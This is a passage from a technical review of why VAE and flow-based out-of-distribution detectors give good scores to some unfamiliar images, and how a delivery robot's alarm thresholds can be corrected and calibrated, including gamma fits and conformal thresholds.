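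Compression made the VAE's loss worse without a proportional drop in detection. Bansal and colleagues explain that a detector only needs unfamiliar inputs to have higher KL terms than familiar ones, so if compression raises both equally, the AUROC stays the same. This no longer holds at about 90% pruning, because nearly all the weights are zero and the KL term collapses for every input. The AUROC is therefore a better measure to track than the training loss when shrinking a VAE for detection.

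Tracking the AUROC requires unfamiliar examples at design time, which an ordinary VAE detector doesn't need. Bansal and colleagues used bright frames for one detector and artificial rain and snow for the other. A network pruned until it could barely recognise rain might have stopped responding to a blocked path much earlier, and their procedure would not have detected this.

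## Unfamiliar inputs that receive good scores

A detector based on a VAE's loss works only if unfamiliar inputs have higher losses than familiar ones. For some pairs of datasets, the order reverses, and the detector ranks images of a new kind as more familiar than the kind it was trained on.

### Higher likelihoods for the wrong dataset

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this mostly with Glow, a normalising flow. A flow turns an image into noise through reversible steps, which lets a program compute the image's exact likelihood rather than just a lower bound. They trained one Glow on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They then used each model to score held-out images from its own dataset and images from a dataset it had not been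 trained on. The unfamiliar images were MNIST's handwritten digits for the Fashion-MNIST model and SVHN's photographed house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model.

The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Held-out familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
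| --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. Averaging five separately trained Glows gave almost the same result, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same reversal for both pairs.

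Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same shift in histograms for a VAE and for PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Xiao, Yan and Amit measured it in more detail for VAEs in *Likelihood Regret* (2020). With likelihood as the score, their VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.201 for detecting MNIST, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 had 0.193 for SVHN, both far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The CIFAR-10 VAE had an AUROC of 0.008 for MNIST, so it gave nearly every digit a higher likelihood than nearly every photograph.

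The failure depends on the pair. The Fashion-MNIST VAE detected CIFAR-10 and SVHN images almost perfectly, and both VAEs detected random noise.

These are likelihoods, which for camera frames largely track the mean squared error that many robot detectors use. Xiao and colleagues' decoder predicts a probability for each of 256 pixel levels, so their AUROCs don't carry over exactly to squared error. But their VAEs also reconstructed the unfamiliar digits and house numbers surprisingly well, which is a problem for any score based on reconstruction.

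### Simple images score well

The best-tested explanation is that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, scaling them back to full size each time, until each image was a single colour. Glow assigned higher likelihoods as the images became simpler, although nothing except their complexity had changed.

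Serrà and colleagues also compared likelihoods with each image's file size under lossless compression, such as PNG. Across all their datasets, the correlation was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Ranking the images by file size alone, from smallest to largest, would have nearly matched the CIFAR-10 models' ranking from most to least likely. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects likelihoods in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps.

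Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation based on image contrast. A model's log-likelihood tends to fall as images move away from the average image. If two datasets have about the same average, the one with less variance stays closer to that peak and scores higher. SVHN has roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and a lower variance in all three colour channels, so they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their derivation relies on a quadratic approximation and a simplified Glow, but a direct test supported it, since moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

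Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that even a perfect model can have this problem. If the test images come from a distribution $Q$ and the model's density is $p$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how varied its images are. Unfamiliar images pay a penalty through the KL divergence, but if they are much less varied than the training images, their lower entropy can more than make up for it.

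Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves raise a good objection to this. If the training distribution could never produce a house number, a perfect model would assign SVHN zero likelihood, and the KL divergence would be infinite. Real models assign it a high likelihood, so poor fit is probably part of the problem.

Simplicity alone doesn't determine a VAE's score either. Xiao and colleagues tested single-colour images. On the CIFAR-10 VAE, the AUROC was 0.258, so most of them scored as more familiar than photographs. On the Fashion-MNIST VAE, it was 0.928. A single-colour image gets a good score only if the decoder can reproduce it. The Fashion-MNIST decoder probably reproduces all-grey images poorly because it was trained on pictures of clothes with black backgrounds.

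### High density and the typical set

In many dimensions, the point where a distribution is densest can be unlike anything drawn from it. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, whose log density is

$$\log p(x) = -500 \log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

The second term is zero at the origin. For a random sample, $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000 and the second term is about −500. The log density at the origin is therefore about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample. Samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. They lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin. This shell is the typical set, the region where the log density is close to its average over samples.

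Suppose the unfamiliar data come from a Gaussian with the same centre and a quarter of the variance. Their $\|x\|^2$ is about 250, so the second term is about −125, and their log density averages 375 nats higher than that of the familiar samples. The standard deviations are only about 22 nats for the familiar samples and 6 for the unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags low densities would therefore have an AUROC of practically zero, even though it uses the exact density of the familiar data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula gives the same gap. The unfamiliar data's entropy is 693 nats lower, and subtracting the KL divergence of 318 nats leaves 375.

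A detector that flags any input whose log density is more than 67 nats (three standard deviations) from the average in either direction catches both the origin and the shrunken Gaussian. It still misses some strange inputs, such as a point 31.6 units along one axis with zeros in the other 999 positions. That point has exactly the typical log density, although a sample like it would practically never occur.

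Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that SVHN images, like the origin of this Gaussian, have high likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. In support, they note that samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, despite the high likelihood of SVHN. They also note that *WAIC, but Why?* considers typicality but concludes that it isn't a crucial factor. The debate continues, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three competing explanations from the literature: typical sets, errors in the model's density estimate, and low-level features that many datasets share.

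### Shared low-level features

Most pixels in an image are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the image shows. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST gave high likelihoods to images with a lot of black background, with a correlation of 0.85 between the likelihood and the share of zero-valued pixels. MNIST digits are thin strokes on black, so they receive high likelihoods. The paper also reports a similar effect in DNA, where a model's likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C.

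A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, with fine detail represented near the pixels and more abstract content at the top. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, passed the same images through both and compared the results layer by layer. The results from the two networks correlated strongly in the early layers and less strongly in later ones.

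They then rebuilt images by sampling the lower layers from the decoder's predictions instead of using the encoder's values. In photographs of faces, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then vanished. Digits passed through the Fashion-MNIST network looked more and more like clothes. The lower layers had supplied the detail that made unfamiliar images look familiar.

This fits the evidence on complexity, because edges and flat areas occur in every dataset and a simple image contains little else. The delivery robot's corridor VAE may have learned edges and flat areas in general. Those also make up much of a loading bay or a lift, so the VAE could give these unfamiliar places good scores too.

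### A prior of the wrong shape

A standard Gaussian prior has a single central peak, but training data often fall into separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a model that stretches one peak over two clusters also assigns high likelihood to the empty space between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow with a standard prior gave familiar points an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and unfamiliar points an average only slightly lower, at −4.87. With a two-peaked prior, the average for unfamiliar points fell to −40.11.

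Building a prior with several peaks for images means assigning each training image to a peak before training, by its label or by automatic clustering, and placing the peaks far apart. In a VAE trained on the trousers and sneakers of Fashion-MNIST, this prior raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from about 1,648 to 2,822 nats, which gave the digits a much lower likelihood than the clothes.

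But another of their results suggests that the mismatch is not the full explanation. VAEs with a standard prior, trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone, still gave MNIST higher likelihoods (1,977 and 1,578 nats) than the two-peaked model did, even though one kind of clothing should fit a single peak fairly well. For a robot with one VAE per sub-policy, training each VAE on a narrow set of scenes may therefore not solve the problem.

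Kamoi and Kobayashi also conclude that the method is difficult to apply to complex datasets, even with prior knowledge about their clusters. For CIFAR-10, they had to cut the training data down to one cluster of images from each of two classes.

### Reconstructing too much

An unfamiliar image can also get a low loss because the VAE reconstructs it accurately, including its details. This problem is separate from that of simple images, and it directly affects mean squared error.

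A linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct an input far from its training data. Suppose it has one latent variable and trains on points $(t, 2t)$ with $t$ between −1 and 1. It learns the line through them and reconstructs every input as the nearest point on that line. The input $(1, 0)$ is off the line and has a squared error of 0.8. The input $(10, 20)$ is far from all the training data but lies on the line, so its error is zero. With two latent variables, the network could copy every point in the plane.

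Deep networks have more capacity to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), a larger latent space and a flexible architecture can allow the encoder and decoder together to become the identity function, which returns any input unchanged. A decoder that has learned to place edges, corners and patches of colour wherever the code specifies can reconstruct a house number as easily as a truck.

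Changing $\beta$ to tighten or loosen the bottleneck doesn't seem to help much. Xiao and colleagues trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, and the likelihood AUROC for SVHN stayed between 0.153 and 0.194. The KL term can detect an input like $(10, 20)$, but it usually makes up only a small part of an image's loss.

### Correcting the score

Several corrections compare the likelihood with a second quantity that has the same bias. The table shows AUROCs for VAEs on the two classic pairs. The last row comes from Havtorn and colleagues, and the others come from Xiao and colleagues. The two groups used different VAEs, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

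| Score | MNIST, after training on Fashion-MNIST | SVHN, after training on CIFAR-10 | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 0.201 | 0.193 | None |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 0.924 | 0.265 | A second VAE |
| Complexity correction, PNG | 0.946 | 0.912 | Compressing each image |
| Complexity correction, JPEG2000 | 0.553 | 0.908 | Compressing each image |
| Likelihood regret | 0.988 | 0.875 | Optimisation for each image |
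| Hierarchical likelihood ratio | 0.964 | 0.811 | Extra passes through a layered VAE |

**Likelihood ratios.** Ren and colleagues train a second, "background" model on images in which they have replaced a random share of the pixels, usually 10–20%, with random values. This destroys shapes but keeps general statistics such as the amount of black. The score is

$$\log p_{\text{main}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

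and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. Whatever both models predict equally well cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming images cancels too, on average. With PixelCNN++ the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 on SVHN.

With VAEs, the SVHN result drops sharply to 0.265. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a VAE's bottleneck smooths out the background, which leaves less contrast between the two models. The method also needs some unfamiliar images, real or simulated, to choose how many pixels to replace. For this, Ren and colleagues used a dataset of letters for one pair of datasets and greyed photographs for the other.

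Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood for image complexity, using a file compressor as the background model. Their score is the negative log-likelihood minus the compressed size, both in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 4.1 and compresses to 5.5 bits per dimension, while a blank image has 2.5 and compresses to 0.1. Judged by likelihood alone, the blank image seems more familiar. After the subtraction, the photograph scores −1.4 and the blank image 2.4, so the blank image is correctly ranked as less familiar. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.083 to 0.950.

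The correction needs no training and little computation, but the choice of compressor matters, as the two MNIST results in the table show. It also requires a likelihood in bits, so an engineer can't subtract a file size directly from a mean squared error. With VAEs, the correction failed on random noise, where the PNG version had an AUROC of 0.032 on CIFAR-10. Noise hardly compresses, so the correction subtracts too much. This result may be partly an artefact, because Xiao and colleagues report that the VAE needed 5.98 bits per value for noise, and no normalised model can average under 8 bits on independent, uniformly random 8-bit values.

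**Likelihood regret.** This is the one correction in the table designed for ordinary VAEs. The program first computes the likelihood bound with the trained encoder. It then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the latent distribution, or the encoder's weights, to raise the bound as far as possible for that one image. The regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\, \text{best } q \text{ for } x) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, q \text{ from the encoder}).$$

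If optimizing the code for a corridor frame raises its log-likelihood from −2,900 to −2,880 nats, its regret is 20 nats. If the same process raises the log-likelihood of a plain lift frame from −2,500 to −2,300 nats, its regret is 200 nats. The lift frame has the higher likelihood both before and after optimization, but its regret is larger because the encoder was not trained on lifts and started further from the best code.

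Adjusting only the encoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues also let the decoder change, it could fit any image, and the AUROC for SVHN dropped to 0.195. With the decoder fixed, regret was the only score they tried that did not fail outright on any dataset. Its weakest results with the CIFAR-10 VAE were 0.691 for photographs of scenes and 0.714 for faces, which have textures much like those in CIFAR-10. Regret is slow to compute. Each image took a little under 0.3 seconds on their hardware, enough time for the robot's camera to deliver about three more frames.

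Havtorn and colleagues compare two bounds from the same hierarchical VAE. The ordinary bound $\mathcal{L}$ uses the encoder's values for every latent layer. The other, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, uses them only above layer $k$ and samples the lower layers from the decoder's predictions. The score, $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$, is low when an image can be rebuilt from its abstract description and high when rebuilding it requires the encoder's low-level detail.

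For MNIST, this raised the AUROC from 0.268 to 0.964. A larger ten-layer model reached 0.891 on SVHN. These results use the layer $k$ that gave the highest AUROC on each test pair, so a robot without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet might do worse. The paper also describes a way to avoid this problem, which is to compute the score for every $k$ and use the one that departs most from its range on familiar inputs. The method assumes that unfamiliar images differ in their abstract content, so it could miss a low-level change such as sensor noise.

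**Typicality tests.** The test in Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality paper takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\,\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. A large value in either direction marks the batch as unfamiliar. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar data. Once a VAE is running, this adds almost no computation.

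The test works much better on larger batches. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged 37% of MNIST batches at two images each, 94% at ten and 96% at 25, with false-alarm rates of 3–4%. A robot could collect ten frames in a second, but they would look similar and so carry less information than ten independent images. Larger batches don't help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have matching likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST flagged only 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 images in each.

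**Ensembles.** *WAIC, but Why?* trains several models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, on the theory that models agree less about unfamiliar images. The compute required grows with the number of models. Results have been inconsistent. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.221 on MNIST with five models, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original performance.

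Mixture priors change the model instead of the score, so they add little work once the robot is running. Most of the extra work comes earlier, in sorting the training data into clusters that are compact and far apart.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Diffusion Transformers, a newer kind of image generator, can also "fail catastrophically" at detection. It argues that generative models are not a principled solution, and gives an example in which familiar data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −3 fits much worse but has an AUROC of about 0.92, because its centre happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar data. Improving a model's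 fit therefore doesn't guarantee better detection.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. The best way to separate two known distributions is by the ratio of their densities, and when the unfamiliar data's density is constant, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as likelihood. But images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like static, which VAEs already detect well. Images of a real scene, such as a loading bay, are not uniformly distributed, so the proof doesn't cover them.

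Likelihood looks more promising when it is computed on learned features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trains a diffusion model on features from pretrained image encoders and finds that the resulting likelihoods can work very well. This fits the low-level explanation, since such features drop much of the fine detail that dominates a pixel likelihood. The result also supports training the robot's VAE on pretrained features, though it may not carry over from a diffusion model to a small VAE.

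Flows still give good scores to some unfamiliar inputs. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a memory bank of familiar data and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles that data. Perturbing an image raises its entropy and lowers its likelihood, so familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones without retraining the flow. This order held even when the flow received only noise in place of the image. That suggests the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the memory bank, in which case a simple distance to stored embeddings might work nearly as well.

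For VAEs in particular, *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) studies how to divide latent variables among the layers for detection. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the likelihood paradox as a limit on the whole approach, and tests batches using many internal likelihoods instead of one. None of this work overturns the 2018 finding.

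### Symptoms in a camera detector

On a robot, the warning sign is a loss that rises and falls with the amount of detail in the frame. If the corridor VAE gets the overall brightness right but loses the fine detail, the mean squared error is the variance of the lost detail. The following figures are invented and use the threshold of 0.018 from the earlier example.

| Frame | Standard deviation of lost detail | Mean squared error | Flagged above 0.018? |
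| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corridor | 0.11 | 0.012 | No |
| Corridor, lens out of focus | 0.055 | 0.003 | No |
| Lens covered | 0.02 | 0.0004 | No |
| Corridor with a crowded noticeboard | 0.20 | 0.040 | Yes |

The detector stops the robot for a noticeboard, because its fine detail gives a high loss, but lets the robot drive with a covered lens, because a blank image gives a low one. Wang and colleagues saw false alarms of the first kind in the InFeR tests. A router can also choose the wrong sub-policy for blank frames, because the VAE that reconstructs them best may not belong to the right one.

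A covered lens will produce a high error instead of a low one if the decoder has never learned to reconstruct a dark frame, much as constant images did on the Fashion-MNIST VAE. The engineer can test this in a few minutes by recording the loss while covering the lens, defocusing it and switching off the lights. They can also plot the loss of ordinary frames against their PNG file size. A strong correlation means the detector is largely measuring how detailed a frame is.

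A two-sided threshold flags losses that are too low as well as too high, which amounts to a typicality test on a single frame. Here, a lower limit of 0.006 would catch both the covered lens and the blurred one. This works when familiar losses have a clear minimum, as in a corridor where every view contains doors, signs and skirting boards. If the robot often faces a plain white wall, errors near 0.003 are normal, and the same limit would cause false alarms. A two-sided threshold also misses unfamiliar frames whose losses fall in the ordinary range, such as views of a loading bay that the VAE reconstructs about as well as a corridor. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, the engineer might allow 0.5% on each side, which makes the upper limit slightly less sensitive than that of a one-sided threshold.

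## Setting the alarm threshold and handing over control

A score becomes an alarm once an engineer has chosen a threshold for it, and the alarm only helps if the robot then does something safer. For the delivery robot, the procedure has six steps:

1. Hold out some familiar drives. The VAE must not train on them, because networks usually reconstruct their own training frames a little better than new ones, and a threshold based on training frames would be too low.
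2. Score every frame of those drives with the same program that will run on the robot.
3. Smooth the scores over time, so that one odd frame has less effect.
4. Choose a threshold for the smoothed scores, at a false-alarm rate that the robot's users can accept.
5. Choose the response to an alarm, such as slowing down, stopping or asking for help.
6. Decide when the learned policy gets control back.

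### How many alarms are correct

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare unfamiliar frames are. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1%, one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar frames. Of the 36,000 frames in an hour, 36 are unfamiliar and produce about 32 correct alarms. The other 35,964 produce about 360 false alarms, so only about 8% of alarms are correct.

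Catching more unfamiliar frames barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar frame, that share would be 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of unfamiliar frames would raise it to 47%.

### Why consecutive alarms help less than expected

One remedy is to stop the robot only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the probability that any three consecutive frames all raise one would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the robot would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours.

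But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a noticeboard that causes one false alarm is still in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time. The 360 false alarms then come in runs that average five frames, which makes 72 runs an hour. Each run has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of reaching a third frame, so the robot still stops needlessly 46 times an hour. To get below one needless stop an hour, it would have to wait for 21 alarms in a row. That takes two seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre a second travels two metres.

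Averaging the scores also helps less when neighbouring scores are correlated. Averaging over ten independent frames lowers the standard deviation by 68% compared with a single score. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 for each further frame between them, the reduction is only 15%. Averaging works best against noise that changes from frame to frame, such as a corrupted image. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages over 50 steps and gives the most recent scores the most weight, which reduces the delay that averaging causes.

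### Percentile thresholds

The simplest threshold is a high percentile of the scores on familiar inputs. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reports that Richter and Roy flagged any image whose error exceeded the 99th percentile of training-image errors. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes two other rules from earlier work. One bases the threshold on the largest training error, so a single bad image can raise it far too high. The other uses a multiple of the standard deviation, which can set a poor threshold when the errors have a long upper tail.

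The exact threshold matters little when familiar and unfamiliar images have clearly separate errors. Chen and colleagues say this was true of the structured hallway where Richter and Roy's model car drove, but they expect raw-pixel errors to overlap on real roads. They also show that squared error can be nearly the same for very different changes to an image. Adding noise gave a squared distance of 91.7 from the original and brightening gave 90.6, although convolutional networks tend to cope better with brightness than with noise. A measure of structural similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match, was 0.64 for the noisy image and 0.98 for the bright one.

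### Fitting a curve to the errors

To estimate the percentile that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, an engineer needs well over 10,000 familiar scores, and more if they come from neighbouring frames. Fitting a curve to the scores allows the engineer to extrapolate further into the tail than the data reach.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, do this in a tool called SelfOracle. They treat each pixel's error as normally distributed, so the mean squared error of a frame roughly follows a gamma distribution, whose density is

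$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, x^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta x}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the shape, $\beta$ sets the scale (unrelated to the weight on the KL term), and $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. The program fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the errors on the training frames. It then sets the threshold $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

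The fitted shape parameter for one VAE was 15, which puts the 5% threshold at 1.46 times the mean error, the 1% threshold at 1.70 times and the 0.1% threshold at 1.99 times. If the corridor VAE's errors had the same shape and a mean of 0.012, its thresholds would be 0.0175, 0.0204 and 0.0239. Assuming a normal distribution would put the 1% threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which would flag about 2% of familiar frames instead of the intended 1%.

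The fitted shape also shows how strongly the pixels in a frame vary together. Thirty independent pixels with equal variances would give a shape of 15, but a camera frame has thousands of pixels. The match to the histogram therefore justifies the gamma curve better than the argument about pixels does. But a good match in the middle of the histogram is weak evidence about the far tail, which the extrapolation uses.

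### SelfOracle's results

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on recordings from a driving simulator. Three steering networks each drove two laps of each of three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the training data, and the others added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, alone or in combination. SelfOracle averaged the error over recent frames before comparing it with the threshold.

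The evaluation scored alarms in windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames before a crash or a departure from the road, which left more than four seconds to react. The table gives the VAE's combined results for all three steering networks.

| Measure | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
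| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in training conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Alarms in changed conditions that came before a failure | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6% for that setting. Stocco and colleagues argue that 4.6% is close enough to 5% to support the gamma curve. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted the curve to single-frame errors but applied the threshold to averaged errors and counted false alarms by window.

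The gamma threshold failed badly for one of the other networks tested, a recurrent network that predicts each frame from earlier ones. The network separated the frames well, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with the VAE's 0.924, but its threshold was far too high. At the 5% setting, it predicted only 10% of failures and raised no false alarms in training conditions. A simple autoencoder with one hidden layer did about as well as the VAE, predicting 72% of failures at the 5% setting and 60% at the 1% setting.

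Predictions made up to six seconds before a failure were only slightly worse than those made closer to it. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be because the simulated weather worsened gradually, which gave early signs of trouble. They also did not have the car react to the alarms, and left the design of a response to future work.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration scores and the score of a new familiar input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It sets a threshold without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores.

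Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration scores and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A new familiar score makes 100. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100, and the probability of that is 5/100. The 95th smallest score is therefore the threshold. For $n$ scores and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

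$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

This threshold differs from an ordinary percentile by using $n+1$ instead of $n$, to account for the new score. The difference matters most when there are few calibration scores. In the table, the ordinary 95th percentile is the smallest score that is at least as high as 95% of the calibration scores.

| Calibration scores | Ordinary 95th percentile | Its expected false-alarm rate | Conformal threshold | Its expected false-alarm rate |
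| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 9.5% | 20th smallest | 4.8% |
| 50 | 48th smallest | 5.9% | 49th smallest | 3.9% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 5.0% | 95th smallest | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 950th smallest | 5.1% | 951st smallest | 5.0% |

A 5% level requires at least 19 scores, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the largest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates each task with 19 successful runs, so one unusual run can set the threshold for all later runs of that task.

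The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out this limitation for its own detector. With 19 scores, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose real false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 scores, about one set in 40 does.

### Calibrating on whole drives

Frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Ninety-nine frames from ten seconds in one corridor give little information about the next corridor. A common solution is to use one score per episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each calibration episode, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these maxima and raises an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds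 it.

For the delivery robot, the engineer could record 99 familiar drives of ten minutes each and note the highest smoothed score in each one. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, at most 5% of new familiar drives should contain any false alarm, which is one drive in every 200 minutes of driving. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would give 60 false alarms in a single ten-minute drive. The per-drive limit is stricter, so it needs a higher threshold, which will miss more unfamiliar frames. The calibration drives must also be about as long as the real ones, because a longer drive has more chances to exceed the threshold.

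The threshold can also vary over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses one group of successful runs to measure the mean score $\mu_t$ and the typical spread $\sigma_t$ at each time step $t$. For each run in a second group, the program finds the largest deviation above the mean, in units of the spread. A high quantile $h$ of these deviations gives the threshold

$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t.$$

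This might have helped in Domberg and Schildbach's robot-arm test, where the ordinary error while the arm picked up the ball was higher than the later error from the broken elbow. It suits tasks that follow a regular timetable, so it is less suitable for a delivery robot that waits for pedestrians. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar threshold but leaves out the small-sample correction, so it describes its error level as approximate.

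Exchangeability can fail even with whole episodes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that scores shift after calibration when hardware wears, sensors drift, or the surroundings or the way people operate the robot change. A delivery robot calibrated in summer may exceed its 5% limit when leaves cover the car park in autumn, and the engineer would have to recalibrate it.

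### What familiar data cannot guarantee

A conformal threshold on familiar data limits false alarms but not missed detections. A detector that outputs a random number regardless of the camera image satisfies the 5% bound but catches only 5% of unfamiliar frames. A covered lens with an error of 0.0004 will never trigger an alarm for high errors, however carefully the engineer chose the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states that without failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, calibration can't guarantee that a detector will catch failures. Calibration also can't limit alarms in unfamiliar situations that the policy would have handled well.

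Prashant and colleagues make a stronger claim for their transition detector, COTD. They say it is guaranteed to detect unfamiliar transitions at a rate of $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the fraction used to set the alarm threshold. COTD consists of five conditional VAEs, each of which reconstructs the next state given the current one. The action is not a separate input, because the policy is fixed and the state largely determines the action. To set the threshold, they run the policy in its training environment, pool and sort the reconstruction errors of all five VAEs, and take the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. COTD flags a transition only if all five VAEs have errors at or above the threshold.

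If $\delta$ is 0.05 and 1,000 calibration transitions give 5,000 errors, the threshold is the 250th smallest error. About 95% of familiar errors are above it, so a single VAE would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. It would also flag at least that share of unfamiliar transitions, provided their errors tend to be at least as large as familiar errors, which can't be verified from familiar data. Setting $\delta$ to 0.95 gives a more usual threshold and keeps false alarms to about 5%, but it also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 5%.

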